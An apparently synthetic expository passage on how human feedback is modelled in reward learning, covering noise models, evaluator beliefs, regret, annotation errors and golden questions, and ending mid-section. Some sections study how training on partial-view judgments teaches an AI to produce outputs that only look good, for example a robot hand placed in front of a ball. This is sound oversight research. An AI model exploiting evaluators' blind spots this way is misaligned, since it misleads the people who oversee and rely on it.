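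The interpretation of the noise matters when a developer wants better labels. Offering evaluators a bonus for picking the better answer should help if the noise comes from limited attention, because in Matějka and McKay's model doubling the stakes has the same effect on choices as halving λ. The bonus has no effect if the noise comes from the evaluator's perception.

The logistic rule doesn't describe carelessness well. An annotator who clicks at random on one pair in ten and otherwise always picks the better answer is right 95% of the time, however large the gap. Fitting the rule to pairs with a gap of 1 gives β = 2.94, and fitting it to pairs with a gap of 3 gives β = 0.98. A single β for all pairs would overstate the errors on close pairs and understate them on easy ones. It is better to model random clicks separately, as part of how a judgment becomes a label.

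### From comparisons to demonstrations and corrections

People also teach AI systems by showing what they want or by fixing what went wrong. Jeon and colleagues treat all of this feedback as a noisy choice, which they call a reward-rational choice. The modeler has to specify the choice set, meaning everything the person could have done, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the behavior it stands for. The probability of choosing option c is then

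P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the value of a behavior and the sum runs over the whole choice set. If an option could stand for several behaviors, r becomes an average over them. Jeon and colleagues had robots in mind, and the table gives three of their cases.

| Feedback | Choice set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors on display | Itself |
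| Demonstration | Every behavior the person could have shown | Itself |
| Correction, such as a push on a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |

Corrections need a grounding function, which maps a push to the path it produces, because the robot can only evaluate the path. The approach also covers less obvious feedback, such as switching a robot off. The person has chosen stopping over continuing, and the robot can learn from this that its plan was bad. If the errors in different pieces of feedback are independent, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities.

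Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with comparisons in simulated grid worlds. Demonstrations helped the learner most at the start, when it had little information about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment measures the most that each type of feedback could convey. Annotators who write ideal answers for a language model are also giving demonstrations, and their mistakes might change the result.

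Demonstrations are informative because the person has turned down a huge number of alternatives. But nobody observes which alternatives the person considered, and a learner that assumes the wrong ones will draw wrong conclusions. Cundy and Filan describe someone who takes a taxi across a city after considering walking, but who never thought of borrowing a friend's bicycle. A learner that assumes the person considered every possible route may conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan instead model people as choosing among familiar routines as well as single actions. In Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another to reach a target, their model predicted players' targets much more accurately than the standard one. Written answers have the same problem, since the writer may never have thought of a better answer. Comparisons largely avoid it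 because the person is shown both options.

### Near-duplicates and irrelevant alternatives

Luce derived his rule from an axiom called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which states that the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B does not depend on what else is available. The exponential formula satisfies this axiom because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio.

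The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in 1960, and his objection is now usually presented as a puzzle about buses. A traveler takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, and the traveler doesn't care about color. Luce's rule now gives each option a probability of one third, although the traveler should still take the train half the time.

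Answers to a prompt can pose the same problem, especially if they all come from one model. Suppose A is terse, B is detailed, and evaluators choose each half the time. B′ is a copy of B with one word changed. When all three appear together, Luce's rule gives A a third of the choices, and another copy would reduce its share to a quarter. The error comes from treating the noise in B and B′ as independent, when anything that makes an evaluator like B more today will also make them like B′ more. Thurstone's r can represent this shared noise. With normal noise, equal average values and a correlation of 0.9 between B and B′, evaluators choose A 45% of the time and B and B′ 27.5% each.

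Pairwise labels can also reveal the problem. Suppose B′ corrects a typo in B, and evaluators prefer it to B 95% of the time, which is a gap of 2.94 on the logistic scale. Since A and B are evenly matched, the logistic model predicts that B′ will also beat A 95% of the time. But someone who wants a terse answer will rarely change their choice because of a typo. Thurstone's full formula allows B′ to beat B easily and A only narrowly, because it divides the small gap between B′ and B by a very small standard deviation.

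However, pairwise labels cannot show which correlated model is right. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for normal noise with arbitrary correlations. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average values and correlations predict exactly the same choice rate for every pair. In the simplest case, all the options have the same average value, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations.

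Choices among three options supply the missing information. For A, B and B′, every pair splits evenly whether or not the noise is correlated, but A's share of three-way choices rises from 33% with independent noise to 45% with a correlation of 0.9. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choice rates determine all the average values and correlations, apart from the unit of the scale and anything that shifts every option equally. They also give an estimation method and show that the number of labels it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is close to the best possible. But their bound on that number also includes the probability of the rarest ordering of any three options, raised to the power −24. This makes the bound too large to give a developer a realistic idea of how many labels to buy, although it does prove that learning is feasible.

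Correlated models have so far brought little practical benefit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used each model to predict a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. On artificial data with strong correlations and equal average values, the logistic model and a correlated model trained on pairs did no better than guessing, while a correlated model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time. On real preferences for sushi, jokes and films, the model trained on three-way choices was right 68% of the time on one sushi dataset, against 66% for the logistic model, and was within one percentage point of the logistic model on the other datasets. Correlated models trained on pairs usually did worse than the logistic model, for example 55% against 59% on one set of film ratings. None of these datasets contains answers from language models, where near-duplicates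 may be more common.

Correlations made more difference to the choice of a menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logistic model recommended two kinds of tuna. The correlated model recommended one kind of tuna and sea urchin, which some people love and others avoid. More people in the test group found their favorite on this second menu. A developer who wants to show users several different answers faces a similar problem.

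Rational inattention handles duplicates without needing correlated noise. If the evaluator knows in advance that B and B′ are equally good, the two copies share the prior term that B had alone, and A is still chosen half the time. Matějka and McKay also show that adding an option can make an existing one *more* likely to be chosen, which is impossible in any random utility model. For example, an evaluator might be ready to accept B without checking anything, but then see a startling claim in a third answer, look it up, and learn from the source that A was right.

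### Which model to use

The logistic rule is a sensible default for labels on pairs of anonymous answers. It fits about as well as a model with normally distributed noise when the gap in value between answers is ordinary, is less affected by stray clicks, and extends to larger sets with a single formula. It is less accurate when the options include near-duplicates, a problem developers can partly avoid by not showing them together.

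Normal noise is the better choice when some answers are harder to judge than others, or when the noise in different answers is correlated, because Thurstone's formula has parameters for both. These extra parameters are useful only if the data can determine them. Determining the correlations requires choices among three or more answers, and the film results suggest that a developer with only pairs should keep the simpler model.

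A prior term is worth adding when evaluators can guess an answer's quality from its length, its formatting or the name of the model that wrote it. The developer can check for this by hiding the cue, or by paying more for accuracy and seeing whether the cue's influence shrinks. Reward-rational choice is useful when comparisons arrive together with demonstrations or edits and the developer has a good idea of which options people were choosing from.

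Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many human errors are systematic rather than random. People misjudge probabilities in predictable ways, react to how a question is framed, and stick too closely to the first number they see. Adjusting β cannot represent either these errors or the effects of missing information. In the two-summaries example, where 60% of evaluators overlook the error in B, raising β from 1 to 3 makes every evaluator more likely to choose the summary that seems better to them. As a result, the share of judgments favoring A, the accurate summary, falls from 45% to 41%.

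## Modelling what the evaluator sees and believes

An evaluator who chooses with perfect consistency can still pick the wrong answer if they first form a mistaken belief about what they are looking at.

Such mistakes have two main causes. Sometimes the evaluator can't see what matters, as when an assistant uses websites and software in the background and the user sees only its final message. At other times the evaluator sees everything but can't assess it, as with a long mathematical proof.

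A feedback model can include these beliefs, so that a learner connects each label to what the evaluator thought they were judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. A learner that treats their approval as a judgment of what actually happened learns that holding a hand in front of a ball is good. If the feedback model includes the evaluators' belief that the hand had grasped the ball, the learner can infer that grasping is good, which is what they meant.

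### Choosing by expected value

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this idea into a formula. They describe an agent's behavior as a sequence of states of the world, s, with a total value G(s), called its return. For a single answer to a prompt, s is simply the answer and G(s) is its target value. The evaluator sees only an observation o, and gives each sequence s that might lie behind it a probability B(s | o). The judged value of the observation is the expected value under this belief:

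(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

The evaluator then chooses between two observations by the logistic rule:

P(o over o′) = σ(β × [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

B is a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence. Each row must sum to one, but the beliefs don't have to be accurate or even sensible. In reward-rational choice terms, B is the grounding function, because it maps what the evaluator picks to what they believe it stands for.

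An invented example has three summaries. One is accurate, one contains an error the evaluator can't see, and one is poor. The first two look alike, and the evaluator thinks a summary that looks this good has a 0.7 probability of being accurate. They always recognize the poor one.

| | Accurate | Unseen error | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Belief on seeing a good-looking summary | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
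| Belief on seeing a poor-looking summary | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The evaluator values a good-looking summary at 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−4) = 1.6. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers it to the poor summary in 83% of comparisons, whether or not the good-looking summary contains the error.

### What standard training learns from these labels

Standard reward modeling omits B because it assumes that evaluators see everything. Lang and colleagues prove that if each sequence always produces the same observation, the standard method, given unlimited labels, scores each sequence at its judged value plus a constant. In the example, both good-looking summaries score 1.6 and the poor one scores 0. Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, says in episode 33 of Filan's podcast AXRP that training optimizes the reward that people estimate from what they observe.

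A score of 1.6 is the correct average value of the good-looking summaries if 70% of them are accurate. Lang and colleagues show more generally that the judged and true averages agree when the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it. But training on this score does not make accurate summaries more common, because flawed summaries that look good get the same score. The score can also go out of date. If the share of accurate summaries later falls to 40%, a good-looking summary is worth −0.8 on average, which is less than a poor one, but the reward model still gives it 1.6.

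Lang and colleagues also describe how a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that only looks best differs from the one that is best. Evaluators must either overestimate its value by more than they overestimate the best policy's, or underestimate it by less while its true value is lower, or both. The paper's example of the second case is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which gives the advisor a more accurate view of the student's progress but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

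### Values that no number of labels can separate

A developer who knows B can try to work backwards from judged values to true ones. In the example, this means finding values for the three summaries that give a good-looking summary an expected value of 1.6 and the poor one a value of 0. The true values (4, −4, 0) fit, but so do (1, 3, 0), since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. Under the second set, the summary with the error is the best of the three. Both sets give the same probability for every label, so collecting more labels can't show which is correct.

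Lang and colleagues characterize all such alternatives. If G is the true return function, another return function G̃ predicts exactly the same choices whenever

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

and in no other case. Here c is a constant added to every value. It is harmless, because it doesn't change which behavior is best. The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to the values that leave the judged value of every observation as it was. Γ is the matrix that adds up the rewards of individual states to give the return of a whole sequence, and its image, im Γ, is the set of returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The symbol ∩ means that G′ has to belong to both sets. Lang and colleagues call this overlap the ambiguity. When it contains only zero, the labels determine the true values up to the constant.

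For the three summaries, ker B consists of all multiples of (3, −7, 0), because a gain of 3 with probability 0.7 cancels a loss of 7 with probability 0.3. Subtracting (3, −7, 0) from the true values gives (1, 3, 0), and subtracting ten times as much gives (−26, 66, 0). Both fit the labels as well as the true values do. If each summary is a separate state with its own reward, Γ rules out none of these.

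Γ becomes useful when different sequences have something in common. Suppose there is a fourth summary, which is as fluent as the first two and contains an error that every evaluator notices. Suppose also that fluency is always worth w and an error always adds e, both measured relative to the poor summary. The evaluators judge the fourth summary to be worth −4, which gives two equations:

w + 0.3e = 1.6
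w + e = −4

The solution is w = 4 and e = −8, which correctly values the accurate summary at 4 and the one with the unseen error at −4. The estimate of how bad the missed error is comes from labels on an error that evaluators notice. This assumes that both errors are equally bad, which cannot be tested with these labels.

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to let evaluators see more in some of the comparisons. If they sometimes receive proof that a summary is accurate, we can infer from the labels that an accurate summary is worth 4. We can then solve 0.7 × 4 + 0.3x = 1.6 for the value x of the flawed summary, which gives −4. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing these expensive comparisons with cheap ones, or letting evaluators question the agent about what they can't see. The second option requires some way of getting truthful answers from the agent.

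### When the assumed belief is wrong

No developer will know B exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes are tolerable if there is no ambiguity. When the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred values is at most

ρ × (size of G) × (a factor that depends on B)

The factor can be large if B nearly leaves an ambiguity. In the four-summary example, a developer who believes the evaluator's odds are 75/25 instead of 70/30 infers a penalty of 7.5 for an error instead of 8. If the evaluator instead thinks that 90% of good-looking summaries contain an error, a developer who assumes 95% infers a penalty of 16, twice the true figure. This evaluator treats a good-looking summary almost like one with a visible error, so the developer has to infer the penalty from a very small difference.

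Lang and colleagues tried the approach on two toy tasks. In each, a simulated agent installs software and a simulated evaluator reads a log that does not always show what happened. They varied the evaluator's belief about what a silent log means, giving four cases in total, and trained reward models on the evaluator's exact choice probabilities. Standard reward modeling did not lead to the best policy in any case, while modeling the evaluator's belief did in three. In the fourth, an ambiguity remained, which explains the failure. An ambiguity also remained in one of the successes, which Lang and colleagues put down to luck, so the theory accounts for only two of the three successes.

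The experiment gives the learner the correct B, so it supports the mathematics but doesn't show that anyone could apply it to real annotators. Knowing B doesn't guarantee an improvement. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the values that fit the labels lead to a worse policy than ignoring the evaluator's beliefs.

Long interactions add another difficulty, because beliefs about a hidden state need updating at every step and each update can introduce a new error. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyze a learner in this position. Their learner has to estimate hidden facts, such as a user's goal, from text and clicks, using an imperfect model of how those facts change and what they cause the user to do. They bound the average error in its beliefs after t steps by

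(1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α) × (error from one step)

where α, which has to be below 1, depends on how quickly the hidden state loses its connection to the past and on how much the observations reveal. With α = 0.5 the accumulated error is never more than twice the one-step figure, and with α = 0.9 it is never more than ten times that figure.

Collecting more labels then reduces the part of the learned reward's error that comes from having too few comparisons, but not the part that comes from the wrong beliefs. A technical correction that keeps the calculation stable adds a third part. A developer who already has many labels may therefore gain more from a better model of the hidden state than from more labels. However, the condition on α is strict, and it fails if the hidden state never changes, as when a user has one fixed goal throughout a conversation. Zolnouri and Cayci's experiments use synthetic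 data, so they don't show how much error the wrong beliefs cause for real users.

### Features instead of whole histories

The matrix B needs a probability for every sequence of states that might lie behind an observation. People don't think this way about anything complicated, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. Lang and Forré replace the sequences with features, which are properties that people care about, such as whether a program works or a story is scary. Let λ(s) list how strongly each feature is present in s, ε(o) list how strongly the evaluator *believes* each one is present after seeing o, and R list how much the evaluator likes each feature. Then

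true value: G(s) = Σ λₖ(s) × Rₖ
judged value: G_O(o) = Σ εₖ(o) × Rₖ

where k runs over the features. The weights R are the same in both lines. Evaluators can be wrong about which features an answer has, but their judgments still reflect what they care about, and this is what allows a learner to get from one line to the other.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories, and only four features matter.

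| | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Story 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Story 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Story 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Her ratings of stories 2 and 4 together show that she values non-linear storytelling at +2 and moral lessons at −1. Her rating of story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and her rating of story 3 gives +1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how much she would like any other story. If somebody already knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three ratings would be enough.

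Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds whenever the feature list λ(s) of every possible sequence is a weighted sum of the belief lists ε(o) for the observations that evaluators judged. Lang and Forré illustrate this with people who assess code and miss a security vulnerability in one piece. If these evaluators never notice a vulnerability in any other piece, their judgments contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a learner could give vulnerabilities a positive weight without contradicting any feedback. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluators do notice a vulnerability makes the model complete, even though they still miss the first one. So evaluators need to notice every relevant kind of flaw some of the time, and the learner needs information about when they did.

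Assumptions about what people value can also make a model complete. In another example, an evaluator looks from below at a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. Their feedback can't rule out a reward for pressing the button in one position and an equal penalty for pressing it in the mirror-image position. If the learner assumes that the evaluator values a scene and its mirror image equally, no ambiguity remains.

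A belief model is useful only if it is easier to specify than the values themselves. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" fits any feedback perfectly. But to specify it, a developer would have to know how good every sequence is, which is what they wanted to learn from the feedback.

### Borrowing the features from a language model

Developers don't have a list of the features people care about or a record of what each evaluator believes about them. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model can replace the true one. A model covers the true model if it can reproduce every combination of true and judged values that the true model allows. A covering model can use quite different features from the evaluator's, and it may leave more ambiguity. But if it is also complete, fitting it to the feedback gives the correct values, even though nobody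 has specified the evaluator's features.

Covering holds if the same linear function translates both the substitute's features and its beliefs into the evaluator's. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a capable language model as the substitute features. They cite research that used simple linear functions to extract many human concepts from such activations.

In the proposed procedure, a developer first computes activations that imitate the evaluator's understanding of each observation, and fits weights that predict the feedback from those activations. The developer then applies the same weights to the activations of a model that has the full information, and uses the result as the score.

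The hardest part is imitating what the evaluator understands. If the evaluator lacked some information and the language model has no other advantage over them, it may be enough to show the model only what the evaluator saw. This is ordinary reward modeling, except that the reward model is given no more information than the annotator had while it learns from their labels. If the evaluator saw everything but failed to understand some of it, the model must fail to understand the same parts. Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

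No experiments have tested the proposal yet. A model that can write what a particular person would say may still represent the truth internally, in which case its activations would not match the person's beliefs. The theory also requires an exact match, and Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work. Their main results assume that evaluators give numerical scores. Comparisons determine scores only up to an unknown constant, and the guarantee then generally fails when the learner moves from one set of activations to the other. The language model also needs to detect the flaws that people miss, so its understanding of the answers limits how well the method can work.

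### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Evaluators may also respond to something other than the total reward of what they see. When they compare two clips of an agent at work, most feedback models assume that they add up the rewards within each clip, a total known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. They measure this by regret, the value an agent loses by not acting as well as possible:

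regret = V(start) − [rewards during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most value that anyone could still obtain from a given position. The evaluator then chooses by the logistic rule, preferring the clip with less regret:

P(A) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In clip A it starts five steps away and takes two steps towards the goal. In clip B it starts three steps away and takes two steps in the wrong direction. Both partial returns are −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret of A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of B is −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of choices favor A. When outcomes are random, Knox and colleagues replace the actual result of each action with its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

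Labels based on regret also contain information that labels based on partial return lack. If the agent gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, it would do best to avoid the goal forever. This change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the partial-return model predicts the same labels as before, while the regret model predicts different ones. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels always determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

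Knox and colleagues tested both models on choices made by workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers compared clips from a delivery game played on a grid, in which players earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for running into a sheep, and lost a point or two on most moves. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and the rewards it learned led to better play. This is good evidence for using the regret model in a simple game where people can see the best route. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators with less expertise may not recognize good decisions. They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their instructions and the interface. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) follows up on this possibility by investigating how to encourage people to give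 preferences that fit a chosen model.

A learner that assumes the wrong model will misread the labels. In the example, every step has a reward of −1, but each step in clip A has a regret of 0 and each step in clip B has a regret of 2. If evaluators choose by regret and the learner assumes partial return, it will treat 0 as the reward for each step in A and −2 as the reward for each step in B. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the consequences of this mistake.

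The two models agree when both options start from the same point, run to the end, and involve no chance. Two complete chatbot answers to the same prompt usually meet these conditions. The choice of model matters more when evaluators compare unfinished work, such as the first hour of two attempts at a programming task.

### What the evaluator expects the agent to do next

To judge unfinished work, an evaluator has to guess how it will end. Knox and colleagues define V as the value of the best possible continuation, but an evaluator may expect the agent to do worse.

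Suppose a coding agent has started two attempts at fixing a program. One is a complete rewrite, worth 10 if the agent finishes it and 0 if it doesn't. The other is a small patch, which will certainly work and is worth 4. Two evaluators agree on what a finished rewrite is worth but disagree about how often the agent finishes one. The first thinks it finishes 90% of its rewrites, and so values the rewrite attempt at 9. By the logistic rule with β = 1, this evaluator prefers the rewrite to the patch 99% of the time. The second thinks the agent finishes 20%, values the attempt at 2, and prefers it only 12% of the time.

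If the true rate is 20%, labels from the first evaluator will train the agent to begin rewrites worth 2 on average when it could be making patches worth 4. If the true rate is 90%, labels from the second will train it to give up rewrites worth 9. A developer would find nothing wrong with the evaluators' values or consistency in either case. The developer could show them the agent's record on similar tasks before they choose, or have them compare finished work, which takes longer. The developer could also ask each evaluator how likely the agent is to succeed and put the answer into the feedback model.

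### Adjusting for what annotators know

Modeling every belief is a lot of work, and a developer may know only roughly which questions an annotator can judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry rule to account for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true values, given their knowledge and judgment. The work was motivated by reward models often putting too little weight on correctness. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, preference models trained with the adjusted method gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

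One simple adjustment of this kind is to lower β for questions that annotators know little about. Suppose annotators choose the clearer of two answers 75% of the time but the factually correct one only 55% of the time, because correctness is much harder for them to judge. With β = 1 for both questions, the inferred gap in value is 1.10 for clarity and 0.20 for correctness, so a reward model would score a clear but wrong answer above a correct but less clear one. If the developer knows that β is 0.1 for the factual question, the inferred gap for correctness becomes 2.0, which is larger than the gap for clarity.

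Lowering β helps only when annotators lean towards the right answer. In the earlier two-summaries example, 45.4% of judgments favored the accurate summary, which gives a gap of −0.18 when β = 1. Setting β to 0.1 makes the gap −1.8, ten times larger in the wrong direction. A lower β is appropriate for annotators who are unsure, but if they are confidently mistaken, the developer has to model what they believe. The result also depends on how the developer finds out what annotators know. If β for the factual question were really 0.2, the gap would be 1.0 instead of 2.0, and clarity would again count for slightly more than correctness.

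Reliability can be estimated from the labels themselves. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each crowdworker a competence value, which plays the role of β, and estimates these values together with the values of the items. A low competence value could reflect either of the two causes of unreliable work that the paper names, limited knowledge of the subject or rushing through tasks to earn more.

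## Modelling how a judgment becomes a label

Annotators record their judgments through an interface, such as a pair of buttons or a five-point scale, and a sound judgment can become a wrong label. An annotator may mix up left and right, stop reading near the end of a shift, or find two answers equally good but have no button to say so. A developer can often reduce such errors by changing the interface, but first needs a model of how they arise.

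### Slips and random clicks

In the two-summaries example, 5% of labels came out as the opposite of the judgment. For any flip rate ε, and an evaluator who judges A better with probability σ(gap), the same calculation gives

P(label A) = (1 − ε) × σ(gap) + ε × (1 − σ(gap)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(gap)

With ε = 0 this is the logistic rule, and with ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information. At any flip rate in between, the share of labels for the better answer cannot exceed 1 − ε, however large the gap.

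The flip formula also describes inattention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who is fully committed with probability θ and otherwise clicks at random. This gives P(label A) = θ × σ(gap) + (1 − θ) / 2, which is the flip formula with ε = (1 − θ) / 2. An annotator who clicks at random on one pair in ten therefore produces the same labels, on average, as one who reads everything and hits the wrong button on one pair in twenty.

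The paper also gives a second version, in which a less committed annotator has a lower β. But no single β fits an inattentive annotator at every gap, as the earlier example of random clicks showed. This table uses a β for which both versions predict the same labels when the gap is 5.

| Preference gap | Flip model, ε = 0.05 | Logistic rule, β = 0.565 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.708 | 0.638 |
| 5 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
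| 10 | 0.950 | 0.996 |

A developer could not tell the models apart if every pair had a gap of 5, but could if the gaps varied. If the developer knew which pairs had a gap of 1, about 180 labels on those pairs would put the two models' predictions two standard errors apart. In practice, the developer has to estimate the gaps from the same labels, which takes more data.

The choice also affects how a learner responds to a surprising label. When the gap is 5, the plain logistic rule with β = 1 gives a label for the worse answer a probability of 0.7%, so a single such label changes the scores a lot. The flip model gives the same label a probability of 5.6%, mostly because of slips, so the scores barely change. Some loss functions for training reward models use this correction.

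### Position and ties

Flips are symmetric, but some recording errors favor one side. *JABER*, a method for checking labels under shared bias, illustrates the problem for AI judges: *JABER* (2026) lists presentation order among the things that can consistently influence them. A person may also lean towards the answer on the left. A simple model adds a constant δ to the gap whenever an answer appears on that side:

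P(left) = σ(value of left − value of right + δ)

With δ = 0.5 and a true gap of 1, annotators pick the better answer 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. If the software always puts one model's answers on the left, the learner overrates that model by 0.5 on every pair. Random placement removes nearly all of this error, since the two rates average 72%, compared with 73% without bias. If the developer also records the order, the learner can estimate δ and subtract it.

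Ties need a threshold. Suppose an annotator declares a tie whenever the difference they perceive is smaller than t. Then

P(A) = σ(gap − t), P(B) = σ(−gap − t)

and the rest of the probability goes to ties. With a gap of 1 and t = 0.5, annotators choose A 62% of the time, choose B 18% of the time and call a tie in the remaining 20%.

Reward models usually have no output for a tie, so developers must convert tie labels. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes two common training objectives. One ignores labels at or near the midpoint, and the other counts a tie as half a win for each answer. In this example, ignoring ties leaves A with 77% of the labels and an inferred gap of 1.23. Counting them as half gives 72% and a gap of 0.94, so neither method recovers the true gap of 1. If annotators who see no difference guess evenly,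 a forced choice gives the same average result as half-counting, but the guesses add random error that a tie button would avoid.

### Golden questions

A developer can measure slips and inattention directly by mixing in golden questions, which are pairs whose right answer is already known. Liu and colleagues recommend questions whose answers are certain and that look like ordinary work.

Under the flip formula, an annotator's answer is better evidence about attention when committed annotators would agree more strongly on the pair. If committed annotators would split evenly, then σ(gap) = 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5 for every value of ε, so the answer provides no evidence about attention. If committed annotators would all choose A, the error rate is ε. On 50 pairs where they would all agree, someone with a flip rate of 5% gets an average of 2.5 wrong, and someone who clicks at random on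 40% of pairs gets an average of ten wrong.

Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. A developer can find them by taking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident and having experts check the selection. On most of the six preference datasets in the study, the reward model's preference matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. The expert check matters because a reward model can also be confident for a bad reason, such as a response's length, and annotators would then lose pay for correct labels.

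They tried the idea with 90 annotators on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Some golden questions were real comparisons, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". In both cases, annotators who got every golden question right did better on the remaining pairs than those who made a mistake, but the difference was larger for the real comparisons. One would expect this if people notice an obvious test and pay attention only to it.

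Paying a bonus for passing the test creates another problem, because annotators can adjust their effort to the test. If an annotator's effort stayed fixed at a level comfortably above the pass mark, their risk of failing by bad luck would shrink exponentially as the developer added questions. But a longer test also makes it safer to put in slightly less effort. Liu and colleagues show that, once annotators respond this way, the uncertainty about who gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Golden questions are also easy by design, so an annotator can answer all of them correctly and still lack the knowledge to judge a hard pair.

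### Estimating error rates without known answers

Developers can also estimate error rates from how annotators agree and disagree. The standard method comes from medicine, where several observers may record different things about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true response is unavailable.

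Their model assumes that every item has one true class, such as "contains an error" or "clean". Each annotator has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class, so an annotator can make one kind of mistake more often than another. Suppose one annotator flags 60% of the summaries that contain an error and 5% of the clean ones. A flag from this person multiplies the odds of an error by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, while a label of "clean" multiplies the odds that the summary is clean by only 0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4.

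If annotators make their mistakes independently once the true class is fixed, a learner can multiply these probabilities. Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, write the result as

P(class | labels) ∝ P(class) × Π P(label from annotator i | class)

where the product runs over the annotators who labeled the item. Taking logarithms turns it into a weighted vote. Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, both answers are equally likely to be right beforehand, and the votes are A, B and B.

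- If A is right, these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If B is right, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The odds are 4 to 1 for A, although the majority chose B. It would take six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6, all voting for B, to outweigh the one with 0.9.

When the annotators' accuracies are unknown, the learner estimates them with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). The first step uses the current error rates to calculate how probable each class is for each item. The second uses those probabilities to recalculate how common each class is and how often each annotator gives each label to items of each class. The learner repeats both steps until the estimates converge. Dawid and Skene call EM a "slow but sure way" to the maximum-likelihood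 estimates.

Estimating the accuracies can be slow, as the three annotators show. On average, out of 100 items, all three agree on 34, the best annotator disagrees with the other two on 18, and each of the weaker annotators disagrees with the other two on 24. A learner that starts by treating the majority label as correct first estimates the accuracies at 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. When the best annotator disagrees with the other two, the learner at first gives that annotator only a 31% chance of being right. This figure passes 50% by the sixth round and eventually reaches the correct 80%, but the estimate of the best annotator's accuracy takes hundreds of rounds to get within a percentage point of 0.9. The learner relies on the fact that the two weaker annotators each agree with the best one more often (58% of the time) than with each other (52%).

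The basic model gives an annotator the same error rates on every item. GLAD, an extension also described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, sets the probability of a correct label to σ(ability × easiness). For comparisons, this has the same form as the logistic rule, with β as ability and the size of the preference gap as easiness.

### When annotators share an error

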